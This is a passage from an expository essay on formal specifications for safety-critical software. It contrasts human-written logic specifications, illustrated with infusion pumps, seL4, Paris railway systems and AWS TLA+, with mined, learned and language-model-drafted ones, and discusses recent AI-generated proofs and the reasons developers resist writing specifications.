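# Written and Machine-Learned Specifications for Safety-Critical Software: The Case for Each and the Objections

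## What a specification is and the ways to obtain one

A specification states what software must do and must not do. A program can be called correct only relative to a specification. Testers compare the program's outputs with what the specification requires. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that code meets its specification, and a runtime monitor checks a running system for violations. A program can pass all of these checks and still hurt someone if the specification is wrong.

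Verifiers and runtime monitors need a formal specification, meaning one written in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so that a machine can do the checking. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, call writing these specifications tedious and error-prone, and describe their shortage as a major bottleneck for the whole field. Researchers have therefore tried to use algorithms to produce specifications from recorded runs of a program, its code, documents or labelled data. People disagree about whether to rely on the results when lives are at stake.

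Software is safety-critical when its misbehaviour can injure or kill people. One example is the controller of an infusion pump, a device that pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's bloodstream. A patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump delivers a painkiller at a slow background rate (the basal rate) and adds an extra dose (a bolus) when the patient presses a button. The safety chapter of *Open PCA Pump Requirements* (2020), a public set of design requirements for such a pump, opens with "Because PCA pumps can harm or kill patients, safety is paramount." Its table of alarms lists death as the potential harm when the pump delivers too much, and discomfort when the line to the patient is blocked.

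### Requirement, specification and program

The blocked line illustrates the difference between a requirement, a specification and a program, which people often confuse. A requirement is what the people responsible want from the system, usually in ordinary language. The specification describes for the programmer what the software must do to meet the requirement. The program is the code that implements the specification, well or badly.

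In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) distinguished requirements, which are conditions on the world outside the computer, from specifications, which may mention only what the computer and the world share, such as sensor readings and motor commands. Software can neither sense nor control anything else. In Jackson's example, a lift is required to cancel a passenger's floor request if the passenger gets out early. This requirement cannot serve as a specification for a controller with ordinary lift equipment, because no button or sensor identifies the passenger who left.

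To get from the specification to the requirement, engineers need a third ingredient, which is a set of facts about the environment. Jackson wrote the relation as

E, S ⊢ R

where E is the description of the environment, S the specification, R the requirement, and ⊢ means that R follows logically from what stands on the left. For the pump, the three might look like this:

- R: the pump does not go on pushing drug into a blocked line.
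- E: a blockage soon raises the pressure at the sensor above 10 psi, and a motor that is off moves no drug.
- S: if the sensor reads more than 10 psi, the software turns the motor off in the next control cycle.

The 10 psi comes from *Open PCA Pump Requirements*, which also requires the pump to stop "immediately", without finishing the current stroke. "In the next control cycle" is one way to make "immediately" precise enough for a machine to check.

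Real projects write specifications at several levels. In the University of Minnesota's *Infusion Pump Requirements* (2012), the top level requires that, during infusion, the line not be blocked above a certain pressure for more than a certain number of minutes. One level down, the pump must detect a blockage and notify the clinician. Only the bottom level concerns software, which must raise an alarm when the measured pressure exceeds the safe limit. An accompanying table shows that this alarm stops the infusion and prevents further boluses.

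E is often the weak point of the argument. In conventional pumps, pressure can build up very slowly when the drug flows slowly. According to the abstract in IVTeam's *Infusion pump pressure sensing alarms*, the alarm can be up to two hours late at rates of 1 ml per hour or less, and 1 ml per hour is the lowest basal rate in *Open PCA Pump Requirements*. Pressure readings also mostly miss some faults. Fluid sometimes escapes from the vein into the surrounding tissue, and ECRI's hazard report *Infusion Pump Occlusion Alarms Cannot Detect Infiltrations* (2015) warns that the resulting pressure is typically far below the alarm level. In both cases the software satisfies S, but the patient goes without the drug. Jackson distinguished such failures from plain programming errors, for which the example was the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine.

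### Verification and validation

Much of the argument about learned specifications depends on distinguishing verification, which checks whether the program meets the specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification matches the requirement. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* summarizes the distinction with two questions Barry Boehm suggested in 1984, "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, makes the same distinction. In its *General Principles of Software Validation*, verification includes testing that what developers produce meets the requirements they were given, while validation includes confirming that "software specifications conform to user needs and intended uses".

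A machine can do much of the work of verifying software against a formal specification. Validation is harder to automate because it compares the specification with what people want to happen in a physical world that nobody has formalised. Tools can help by deriving consequences of the specification that its writers did not foresee, but a person still has to judge whether those consequences are unwanted.

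The open pump's design documents exist because the FDA wanted a public example of good practice for industry, yet their requirements allow a patient to receive more than the maximum safe dose. *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus* (Vašíček, Arias and colleagues, 2024) found this by translating the core requirements by hand into a logic of events and their effects over time, then checking them with a reasoning program. The requirements forbid a patient's bolus that would take the total over the limit for a set time window, and they halt a clinician's bolus on similar grounds, but they contain no such protection for basal delivery. A patient who takes several boluses soon after the pump starts can stay under the limit because the window still includes time when the pump was off. As the window moves forward, basal flow replaces that empty time and the total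 rises over the limit.

The people who wrote the requirements confirmed that they had left the rule out by accident. A verifier would never have found the gap, because a program that overdoses the patient in this way satisfies every listed requirement. Vašíček and colleagues also found contradictions. For example, one part of the document allows an excessive bolus flow to last 10 seconds before the alarm, while another allows one minute.

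### The pump in temporal logic

Formal specifications of a controller usually concern its traces. A trace is a recorded sequence of events or states from one run. In each cycle, the pump's software reads the sensors, updates its memory and sets the outputs. Let b mean that the line is blocked (strictly, that the sensor reads more than 10 psi) and s that the pump is stopped. A trace then lists which of b and s are true in each cycle, starting from cycle 0.

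Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about such sequences. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". For any formula φ and any cycle i:

- X φ is true at cycle i if φ is true at cycle i + 1 (next).
- G φ is true at cycle i if φ is true at i and at every later cycle (always).
- F φ is true at cycle i if φ is true at i or at some later cycle (eventually).

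The rule for the blocked line becomes

G(b → X s)

The formula means that whenever the line is blocked in one cycle, the pump is stopped in the next. The arrow is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so a run in which the line never blocks satisfies the formula whatever the pump does.

Writing even this small formula requires a decision about whether to include X. *Kairos* (Dabrowski, 2026) presents a prototype tool for verifying controllers that run in cycles, and its running example is also an infusion pump. Its version of the rule omits X and requires the alarm to be on and the motor off in the same cycle whenever the line is blocked or the requested rate is too high. This makes sense because each recorded state in Kairos pairs the inputs the controller has just read with the outputs it has just computed. The same formula would mean something different in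 a system that records its states differently.

LTL formulas describe whole runs, but programmers also need statements about single pieces of code. A precondition is what must hold before a procedure runs, and a postcondition is what the procedure must guarantee afterwards. For example, one step in Dabrowski's controller adds the volume just delivered to the total dose. If the volume is not negative (the precondition), the step can guarantee that the total has not gone down (the postcondition). An invariant is a condition that holds every time execution reaches a given point in a program. One of Dabrowski's invariants is that the motor is off in every controller state except start-up and normal running.

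Kairos connects the two styles by breaking a temporal specification down into preconditions and postconditions for the controller's individual steps. These are chosen so that if every step passes its checks, every run whose inputs meet the stated assumptions (for instance, that no flow rate is negative) satisfies the LTL formulas. For the small pump controller, Kairos generated 86 checks and proved all of them in under a second. A fuller version with patient boluses needed 694 checks and took about half a minute.

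### Too strong and too weak

A specification is too strong if it rejects some correct behaviour, and too weak if it accepts some wrong behaviour. Papers also call a specification that is too strong "unsound" and one that is too weak "incomplete". Three small changes to the pump formula produce both faults. The double arrow ↔ means "exactly when".

| Formula | Correct run: line blocked in cycles 2 to 7, pump stopped in cycles 3 to 8, clinician restarts it in cycle 9 | Correct run: line never blocked, clinician presses stop in cycle 5 | Wrong run: line blocked from cycle 2, pump runs on until cycle 40 |
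|---|---|---|---|
| G(b → X s) | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| G(b → X G s) | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| G(b ↔ X s) | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| G(b → F s) | accepts | accepts | accepts |

G(b → X G s) requires the pump to stay off forever after a single blockage, but *Open PCA Pump Requirements* requires it to resume when someone presses the start button. G(b ↔ X s) allows the pump to stop only for a blockage, so stopping it for a press of the stop button, an empty reservoir, or an air bubble would be a violation. Both formulas are too strong, and a monitor built on either would produce false alarms, reporting violations when the software is correct.

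A specification can be so strong that no program could satisfy it, and some tools check for this. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) applies one to the written specifications of a PCA pump's six software components. Five passed, but the specification for the component that manages the infusion contained a subtly incorrect requirement.

G(b → F s) is too weak because it requires the pump to stop at some point after a blockage but sets no deadline. A runtime monitor could never detect a violation of it, because the pump might still stop later, however long it has kept running. *Formal Consistency Checking over Specifications in Natural Languages* (2014) includes a pump formula of the same form: if the system detects a blockage under automatic control, automatic control must eventually end. Taken alone, that formula would permit an hour's delay.

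The original formula is also incomplete. A pump that never runs satisfies G(b → X s), and so does one that restarts by itself as soon as the pressure drops. Dabrowski rules out the second behavior with another rule, which requires the motor to stay off after an alarm until someone acknowledges the alarm and no alarm condition remains.

Engineers probably notice a specification that is too strong more often than one that is too weak. If it is too strong, a proof fails or a monitor raises an alarm about a healthy pump, and an engineer investigates. A weak specification gives them no such prompt because everything passes.

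### Four ways to obtain a specification

A formula such as G(b → X s) can come from several sources, and a system's developers can also receive requirements without any formula.

- A written specification is a formal specification that people compose from what they intend the system to do, as an engineer would who read the pump's requirements and typed out G(b → X s).
- A mined specification is a readable formula, invariant or state machine that an algorithm infers from how existing programs behave, for example from the logs of pumps already in use.
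- A model-drafted specification is a formal specification that a large language model generates from the requirements, the code or both.
- A data-defined specification conveys the requirement only through labelled examples, or through a model trained on them, as when a developer replaces the 10 psi threshold with thousands of pressure recordings marked "blocked" or "clear".

"Learned specification" covers the last three, and critics often object to them as a single class, although the objections apply to some more than others. One complaint is that nobody can tell what a learned specification means. If a mining algorithm returned G(b → F s), an engineer who knows LTL could read it, notice that the F should be an X, and correct that one letter. Neider and Roy give this readability, together with mathematical precision, as the reason so much research has gone into learning LTL formulas. A neural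 network trained on the pressure recordings computes its verdicts from a large number of numerical weights, which an engineer can't read and correct in this way. An engineer who suspects a mistake can mostly only try the network on more recordings.

Readability has limits for mined formulas too. An algorithm can always fit its examples by listing the differences between the good traces and the bad ones. Neider and Roy point out that the resulting formula is long, hard to interpret and useless for new traces, which is why most methods search for the smallest formula that fits. But if the algorithm sees only good traces, the smallest formula that fits them is "true". That formula is easy to read, but every pump satisfies it, including one that never stops.

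## The case for specifications written in logic by people

An engineer who writes G(b → X s) for the pump starts from what the patient needs, rather than from what existing pumps do. Supporters of formal methods, the field that describes software in mathematics and proves things about it, think safety-critical software should have a specification of this kind. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009), which describes the verification of an operating system's core, makes their boldest claim, that complete formal verification is "the only known way to guarantee that a system is free of programming errors". Supporters also value the specification even if nobody goes on to prove anything, because its writers did not copy it from the code, they had to settle vague points to write it, and an outsider can read it and object.

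### Covering inputs that nobody tests

Dehbonei and Mejia (1994), in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems*, give a rule for automatic train protection, which brakes a train that goes too fast:

current_speed > maximum_allowed_speed ⇒ emergency_brake = TRUE

The limit comes from equipment on the track. If the software stores each speed as a 16-bit whole number, the two speeds alone have more than four billion combinations. Every further variable multiplies that number, so testers can only sample the combinations.

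Dehbonei and Mejia used the B method, in which engineers start from a short mathematical description and turn it into code step by step, proving at each step that the new version agrees with the previous one. The braking rule is an invariant in this description. For each operation of the software, a tool generates a proof obligation, which requires someone to prove that if the invariant holds before the operation, it also holds afterwards. If these obligations are proved and the invariant holds at start-up, it holds in every state the software can reach.

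If an operation only stores a new speed reading v, the engineers can't prove that the brake is on whenever v exceeds the limit m. They know only that the old speed obeyed the rule, and a train doing 50 under a limit of 60 may have its brake off when the next reading is 70. If they change the operation so that it also applies the brake whenever v > m, the proof has two cases, which together cover every possible v. Either v > m and the brake is on, or v ≤ m and the rule doesn't require the brake. The operation that receives a new limit needs its own proof, which exposes a fault that a tester might not think to look for. A train doing a steady 50 breaks the rule when the limit drops to 40.

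Dehbonei and Mejia concluded that they no longer needed to test individual procedures. They kept the functional tests, which compare the finished software with what the customer wants.

Klein and colleagues applied the same kind of reasoning to a much more intricate program, the 8,700 lines of C that make up seL4. seL4 is a microkernel, the small privileged part of an operating system that keeps programs out of each other's memory and passes messages between them. The team wrote an abstract specification of 4,900 lines in the language of Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This specification describes what every call to the kernel does, but not how. For scheduling, it requires only that the kernel pick some program that is ready to run, or else idle. The team also generated a more detailed specification of 13,000 lines from a prototype. It settles such choices, and for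 scheduling it requires that programs take turns in order of priority.

The team then proved that the C code refines the detailed specification and that the detailed specification refines the abstract one. To prove refinement, they defined a relation R that pairs each state s of the lower level with the states σ of the upper level that it may represent. They had to show, for every possible step s → s′, that

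R(σ, s) and s → s′ together imply that some σ′ exists with σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′)

The specification allows a matching step for everything the code can do. If the code and the specification also match at the start, every run of the code corresponds to a run that the specification permits. In the model, user programs can change anything they have access to, in any way, so the result holds for "benign, buggy, or malicious" programs. Therefore, no program can crash the kernel with a malformed request or make it loop forever.

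Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects. The proof uncovered another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The comparison understates a little what testing can find, since the first 16 defects came from ordinary use and not from a systematic search.

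All of this depends on assumptions, which correspond to Jackson's E. In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. On several processors, a further proof now connects the C code to the machine code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the hardware, the assembly code and the start-up code, along with the assumption that devices able to write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel. According to the Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, although people have found small ones in the parts that the proofs assume are correct.

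Heiser (2026) puts the proofs at well over a million lines in *seL4* and lists electric cars among the products that use the kernel. The proofs so far cover only a single processor core. They also leave out the version that controls how much processor time each task may use. That control matters when a safety-critical task shares a computer with less important ones. Heiser expects the proof of that version in 2027.

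### Independence from the code

Checking code against a specification can reveal a mistake only where the two disagree. Suppose the pump's programmer types 100 psi instead of 10. If an algorithm learns the specification from runs of that program, the learned threshold will also be about 100, and the program will pass. An engineer who works from the requirement will write 10, and the verifier will report a mismatch. The error can go undetected only if the engineer makes it too.

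Klein and colleagues describe a small error of this kind. The interrupt controller, a chip that tells the processor when a device needs attention, returns 0xFF when no device is waiting. Most of the C code tested for 0xFF, but one place tested for NULL, which is zero. The proof exposed the discrepancy because the specification had not come from the C code.

The independence was only partial, however, because the programmers wrote the C code from the detailed specification. A misunderstanding in the specification would therefore have passed into the code. While proving the C code, the team also made 34 changes to the specifications to record limits of the implementation, such as the largest permitted identifier for a region of memory.

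An older example is SACEM, a computerised train protection system for the RER A line in Paris. It had more than 60,000 lines of code, which its builders had proved against preconditions and postconditions. Dehbonei and Mejia report that the certification authorities then asked for a check of the postconditions themselves. Engineers wrote a separate formal specification and derived new postconditions from it, which were "more adequate and more complete" than the old ones. Bonvoisin (2017) writes in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, a history of the work at the Paris transport operator, that the formal modelling uncovered about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the builders corrected before the system entered service in 1989.

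SACEM's engineers wrote this specification after the code, and Bonvoisin describes the exercise as modelling the existing software. So writing the specification first may matter less than supporters suggest. Presumably the engineers found the unsafe scenarios by comparing the software with what they knew about trains.

### Finding mistakes in the design

Formal languages force writers to make decisions that ordinary language lets them put off. Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, takes the sentence "all messages are logged" and asks, among other things, whether the system may log a message and later lose the record. Let r mean that a particular message has arrived and l that its record is in the log. Then

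G(r → F l)

allows the record to vanish a moment after the system writes it, whereas

G(r → F G l)

requires it to stay in the log from some point on. Anyone who writes the formula has to choose between them, and will probably have to ask the people responsible which one they meant. The missing dose limit in the open PCA pump came to light in much the same way, when researchers translated its requirements into logic.

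Tools can search a finished specification for mistakes too intricate for anyone to notice while writing it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has done this since 2011 with TLA+, a language for describing every legal behaviour of a system, and TLC, a model checker. A model checker examines every state that a model of limited size can reach, looking for one that breaks a stated property. An engineer might require that the system never lose data it has confirmed as stored. The engineer then describes the design and everything that may happen to it, including network errors, crashes, restarts and actions by human operators.

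*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes how a formal specification exposed a bug in DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Its designer had already tested the production code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. Amazon had run it for long periods under heavy load, and the designer had written informal proofs, which uncovered several early bugs. The designer then learned the specification language TLA+ and specified the system in a couple of weeks. The TLA+ model checker, TLC, ran on ten machines and found that a particular sequence of failures and recovery steps, interleaved with other processing, could lose data. The shortest sequence that produced the bug had 35 steps.

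Testing missed the fault because a random test would have had to hit on one of the few sequences of events that mattered. Even if only two things could happen at each step, there would be about 34 billion sequences of 35 steps. Reviewers were unlikely to find it either, because people tend to dismiss such combinations as too rare to worry about, though Amazon's engineers had seen many equally complicated ones occur in practice. And since the fault was in the design, a reviewer who compared the code with the design would have found that they agreed.

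The designer started using TLA+ late, so this bug was already in the code. For a later feature, which moved data between data centres, TLC caught a mistake early by showing that the initial design would have introduced a subtle bug. Another Amazon team had found a bug only after months of testing and had already designed and reviewed a fix. TLC found the same bug in seconds and showed that the fix did not work.

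One of the specifications revealed no bugs, but writing it exposed several important ambiguities in the algorithm's documentation. The results also don't seem to depend much on who writes the specification. Two engineers separately specified the same algorithm in quite different styles, and both found the same critical bug. By 2015 Amazon's engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and AWS (2023) counted more than 100 TLA+ models in its code repositories.

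Amazon's experience is indirect evidence about software for pumps and trains, because losing a customer's data rarely injures anyone. seL4 is a closer comparison, and its specifications also contained many mistakes. While proving that the detailed specification refined the abstract one, Klein and colleagues made about 500 changes to the two documents, roughly half of them related to bugs in the algorithms or the design.

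### An assessor can read it and object

The braking rule fits on one line, and a railway engineer who has never written a program could still ask whether the brake should come on at the limit or only above it, and what happens if the speed sensor fails. An assessor might ask whether the brake should stay on once the train has slowed down, which the rule does not require. If the same behaviour existed only as thousands of lines of code, just finding the parts to ask about would take days.

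Matra Transport International used the B method to build the software that keeps trains apart on Météor, the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro. The software works out which sections of track are occupied and gives each automatic train a point that it must not pass. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) puts the B description at about 115,000 lines. The description produced 27,800 proof obligations, and the builders proved all of them. The resulting code and data came to 150,000 lines of the programming language Ada.

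RATP, which runs the metro, did not rely on the proofs alone. Its own team read the specification documents, criticised each function and drew up a list of safety properties. One was that the point a train must not pass should never lie beyond another train. The team built 23 models with a different tool and ran more than 5,000 tests. During development it raised 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the software. The B method's promoters say that nobody found a bug in Météor after the proof was complete. That could well be true despite the 110 anomalies, because RATP's team worked in parallel with the builders, and Boulanger and Gallardo do not say how many of the anomalies were in code that the builders had already proved. The 400 criticisms matter more, because a proof that the code meets its specification would probably have missed most of the problems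 they raised.

Bonvoisin describes a later train control system whose assessor had too little to read. Experts from competing suppliers agreed on some of the safety constraints in review meetings but did not document their reasons, to protect trade secrets. RATP worried that future suppliers might misinterpret these constraints, so it commissioned a formal model of the system to check them.

But only people who know the logic can read a specification written in it. When RATP replaced its interlockings, the equipment that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes, it first tried to write the principles in B. It judged the language "far too different" from what signalling engineers knew and switched to a less formal notation that tools could still check. seL4's abstract specification must be even harder for an outsider to read, although its 4,900 lines are about a third of the length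 of the C code when expressed in the same notation.

### What the position concedes

The most obvious objection, which Klein and colleagues raise themselves, is that their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They agree, but reply that the specification is shorter and simpler than the code, and that the proof rules out whole classes of error. Heiser adds that nobody can prove that a specification has all the properties people expect of it, because those expectations are informal. The seL4 researchers have narrowed the gap between the specification and those expectations by proving that it enforces some properties that are easier to state, for example that one program cannot read another's data without permission. The seL4 Foundation still tests verified code, partly to check that the specification describes what the developers intended.

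Amazon's engineers check a model of the design, but they also concede that they do not know whether the code implements it correctly. They had no feasible way to model one kind of failure, in which a server slows down for a moment, its customers' programs give up waiting and send their requests again, and the extra load slows the server further. The service becomes unusable even though no step breaks a logical rule.

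The best-known successes also tend to be systems whose intended behaviour was unusually clear. The designers of a kernel decide for themselves what each call should do. Railways had speed limits and rules for keeping trains apart long before they had computers. The railway software that Dehbonei and Mejia built in B did one thing at a time in a fully predictable order, and they said they could not confirm that the method would suit other kinds of system. Wayne observes that the intended behaviour of CompCert, a verified C compiler, was also unusually clear, since its specification amounts to "this will never miscompile".

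Wayne contrasts it with a program that should distinguish parks from birds. Most people could explain that requirement to another person with a few pictures, but the pictures are only examples. To write the specification in logic, someone would first have to define a park and a bird mathematically.

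## Why developers resist writing and maintaining formal specifications

Few developers write formal specifications, even when the tools require little extra work. Code Contracts, a Microsoft add-on for C#, lets developers write preconditions, postconditions and invariants as ordinary C# expressions. In *Case Studies and Tools for Contract Specifications*, Schiller, Donohue and colleagues (2014) searched an index of open-source software and found that 90 of its 44,440 C# projects, or about one in 500, used Code Contracts.

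Wayne read replies on a question-and-answer site about why people don't use formal methods. Most said either that formal methods cost too much or that websites don't need the same rigour as aeroplanes. The second objection doesn't apply to safety-critical devices such as infusion pumps. The cost objection was a good one until about 2025, but language models have since made proofs much cheaper. Other objections concern the specification itself, and most of those would remain even if proofs were free.

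### Cost and skill

Verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is 23 lines of proof per line of code, and about 435 lines of verified code per person-year. The proof was about 40 times as long as the abstract specification.

Code Contracts require no proof unless the developer wants one, so the 90 projects give some idea of what developers do when they only have to write the specification. They had written 43,823 clauses in 3.5 million lines of code, about one for every 80 lines. Schiller and colleagues used a program to sort the clauses by form and found that 73% only checked that some data was present, for example that a list was not empty. For a pump, such a contract would require that somebody has entered a flow rate, but not that the rate is safe.

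Schiller and colleagues also questioned developers from four of the projects and attributed the pattern mainly to the effort of writing contracts, weak tools and a lack of training. Code Contracts came with a checker that looked for violations without running the program, but to get the full benefit, developers had to add contracts to all the code it checked and describe the outside libraries that the code called. One team found the checker slow and complained of false alarms, and a developer on another project had never heard of it.

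But effort cannot be the whole explanation. In two case studies, researchers offered developers ready-made contracts that a tool had inferred from runs of their own programs. The developers accepted suggestions that sharpened the kinds of check they already made, but one who had never written an object invariant accepted none of the invariants the tool suggested. The evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of people, whose projects included a news reader and a code search engine but nothing safety-critical. Still, all of them had chosen to use contracts, so other developers are probably less keen.

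Skill may be the easier problem to fix. Amazon's DynamoDB engineer needed only a couple of weeks to learn TLA+ and write the specification. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is for engineers who would rather not learn a logic at all. They write each requirement in a restricted form of English, with fixed slots for the condition, the component, the timing and the response, and the tool translates the sentence into temporal logic. The rule for the blocked line would look roughly like this:

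> Whenever line_blocked, the pump shall at the next timepoint satisfy stopped.

The translation means the same as G(b → X s). With FRET, engineers don't need the notation, but they still have to choose between "at the next timepoint" and "eventually", which is the same choice as between X and F.

### Cheap proofs and generic properties

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of a language model because it hardly matters if the model produces nonsense. A small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again.

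Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project of this kind with a partner company, Theorem. Anthropic's language model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a string of bytes to a library. A tool runs the test repeatedly with different strings to try to make the library crash.

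Anthropic and Theorem used the existing fuzz tests as specifications. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, they converted the tests automatically. If P is the compiled test program, the claim to prove is roughly

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, P run on x exits normally

where "normally" rules out crashes, memory-safety errors (such as writing past the end of a block of memory) and failed assertions, which are checks that the programmers put in the code themselves. A fuzz test can only sample these inputs. The number of possible inputs has about 150 million digits.

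EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the no-crash claim for 239 test programs. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, and a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines. In some cases the claim was false, and Claude had to repair the library before proving it. OpenNET reports hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One allowed certain inputs to overflow a block of memory in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

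The guarantee covers only single-threaded programs, and only what the library does when the fuzz test calls it. It also assumes that a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux is accurate. The modeled processor is a RISC-V chip, whereas most servers and desktop computers use x86 chips, whose instructions are harder to model. That limit may be temporary, because *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on a 64-bit x86 processor.

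None of this required anyone to write down what the 123 libraries are for. Almost every program should have the property "does not crash", so a single specification works for all of them. This property is valuable for software that reads files from untrusted sources, because attackers often get in through memory errors.

But generic properties leave out whatever is particular to a program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely cause a failure that automated tools can detect. The open PCA pump's missing limit on basal flow is an example, because a pump could overdose patients for years without a crash or a memory error.

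In the same project, Claude went further in one proof, showing that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for zlib's data format. This proof required a specification particular to the program, which existed because engineers had agreed on it long before. Makers of pump software have no equivalent standard to use.

Google DeepMind's work on Signal, the encrypted messaging service, gives a rough idea of how the effort of proving now compares with that of specifying. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes AI agents that proved security properties of Signal's main code library, for example that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof without human help. Those proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which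 contain the specifications and a model of the processor. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

There are 250 lines of proof for each trusted line, but a checker has verified the proof, so people only need to read the 26,000 trusted lines. Those are still three times as long as all of seL4's C code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the claim, but the figures from Signal support it.

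### No agreed behaviour to write down

*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, distinguishes work that is difficult from work that is merely expensive. It imagines aliens who threaten to destroy humanity unless somebody formally verifies GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. With enough money and mathematicians, humanity succeeds, because people already know what a compiler should do. Then the aliens ask for a verified web browser. Humanity fails, because nobody can say precisely what a web browser is, so there is no specification to prove it correct against.

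The essay's real-world example is the PDF document format, which looks like an easy case because it has a well-maintained standard and many programs that read it. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF as part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and worked closely with the association that maintains the standard.

Most of the PDF files in a large collection were neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. People who cannot open a PDF tend to blame the program that reads it, not the one that produced it, so every PDF reader tries to repair faulty files. Each repairs them a little differently, so the same file can have different meanings in different readers. Galois ended up with a specification that described neither what existing readers do nor what Galois thought they should do.

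Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that the programming language Python has a similar gap, with a reference manual but no precise definition. In practice, the behavior of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, defines the language. The manual barely covers odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while Python is looking up that object in it.

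According to Galois, the systems that people have specified successfully have specifications that use fairly simple mathematics, are easy to reason about, clearly separate the system from its surroundings, have the agreement of designers and users, and change little as the system evolves. A pump controller is easy to separate from its surroundings because it takes input only from sensors and buttons and acts only through a motor, a display and some alarms.

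The open PCA pump does less well on agreement, since its requirements gave two different delays for the same alarm. But a manufacturer can settle this by asking clinicians and choosing a number. Nobody has that authority over PDF, and rejecting faulty files would make millions of existing documents unreadable. The objection therefore seems much stronger for software that many organisations build and everyone uses than for a device with one responsible maker.

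Getting those answers may still take a long time. In the essay's example of a typical conversation, an engineer asks a client whether the specification should allow some behaviour, which the client has never thought about. The engineer explains that allowing it means allowing something else as well. The client hasn't thought about that either, and asks how long this is going to take. According to Galois, a formal specification requires a view of the whole system that its designers usually lack and can mostly do their jobs without. The essay also doubts that starting with a formal specification would be worth the effort for most systems. It ought to be worth the effort for a device that can kill a patient, because the unanswered questions are themselves a hazard.

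### Specifications as long as the code

Critics also complain that a full specification can be as long as the program, in which case its writers will probably make as many mistakes as the programmers did. Andrews and Zhang, for example, had AI agents rewrite CPython's functions line by line in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The Lean code and its proofs already run to 613,318 lines, though the agents have finished only 16% of CPython.

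A line-by-line copy is bound to be long, but many functions have a shorter description that does not follow the code. One function that Andrews and Zhang show calculates how many numbers there are in a Python range, which starts at lo and goes up in equal steps while it stays below hi. When lo is less than hi and the step is positive, the code returns

1 + ⌊(hi − 1 − lo) / step⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The specification could simply be "the number of whole numbers k ≥ 0 for which lo + k · step < hi". If lo is 0, hi is 9 and the step is 3, the range contains 0, 3 and 6, and the formula gives 1 + ⌊8/3⌋ = 3. A programmer who forgot the −1 would get 1 + ⌊9/3⌋ = 4, and the specification would expose the mistake. It is useful because it counts the numbers and does not repeat the arithmetic.

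Some behaviour can only be specified by repeating what is in the code. If a hospital gives each drug its own maximum dose, the only way to specify the limits is to list them, and the program will contain the same list. A developer who types the list twice may catch a mistake in one copy, but learns nothing else from the second. Schiller and colleagues found similar repetition in the 90 projects that used Code Contracts, where 18% of the postconditions merely restated a line of code, for instance by saying that a procedure that stores a value has stored it.

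The usual reply is to specify only what matters most. The Rust programming language does this for memory errors, with a built-in check that every ordinary program must pass. Galois points out that developers already write partial specifications in the form of test cases, each of which specifies what should happen for a single input. Developers keep writing tests because a test is useful immediately and adds no work to the rest of the project.

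A pump maker could likewise write ten or twenty short formulas about blockages, overdoses and alarms, and leave the menu layout unspecified. Such a specification is easy to read but deliberately incomplete, and the gaps are dangerous if its writers overlooked a hazard.

### Specifications that fall behind the code

In another typical exchange described by Galois, its engineers tell a client that the system does one thing and the specification implies another, and the client replies, "Yeah, we changed that 6 months ago". The outdated specification here was an ordinary document, such as a slide deck or a long requirements document, but formal specifications can go out of date in the same way.

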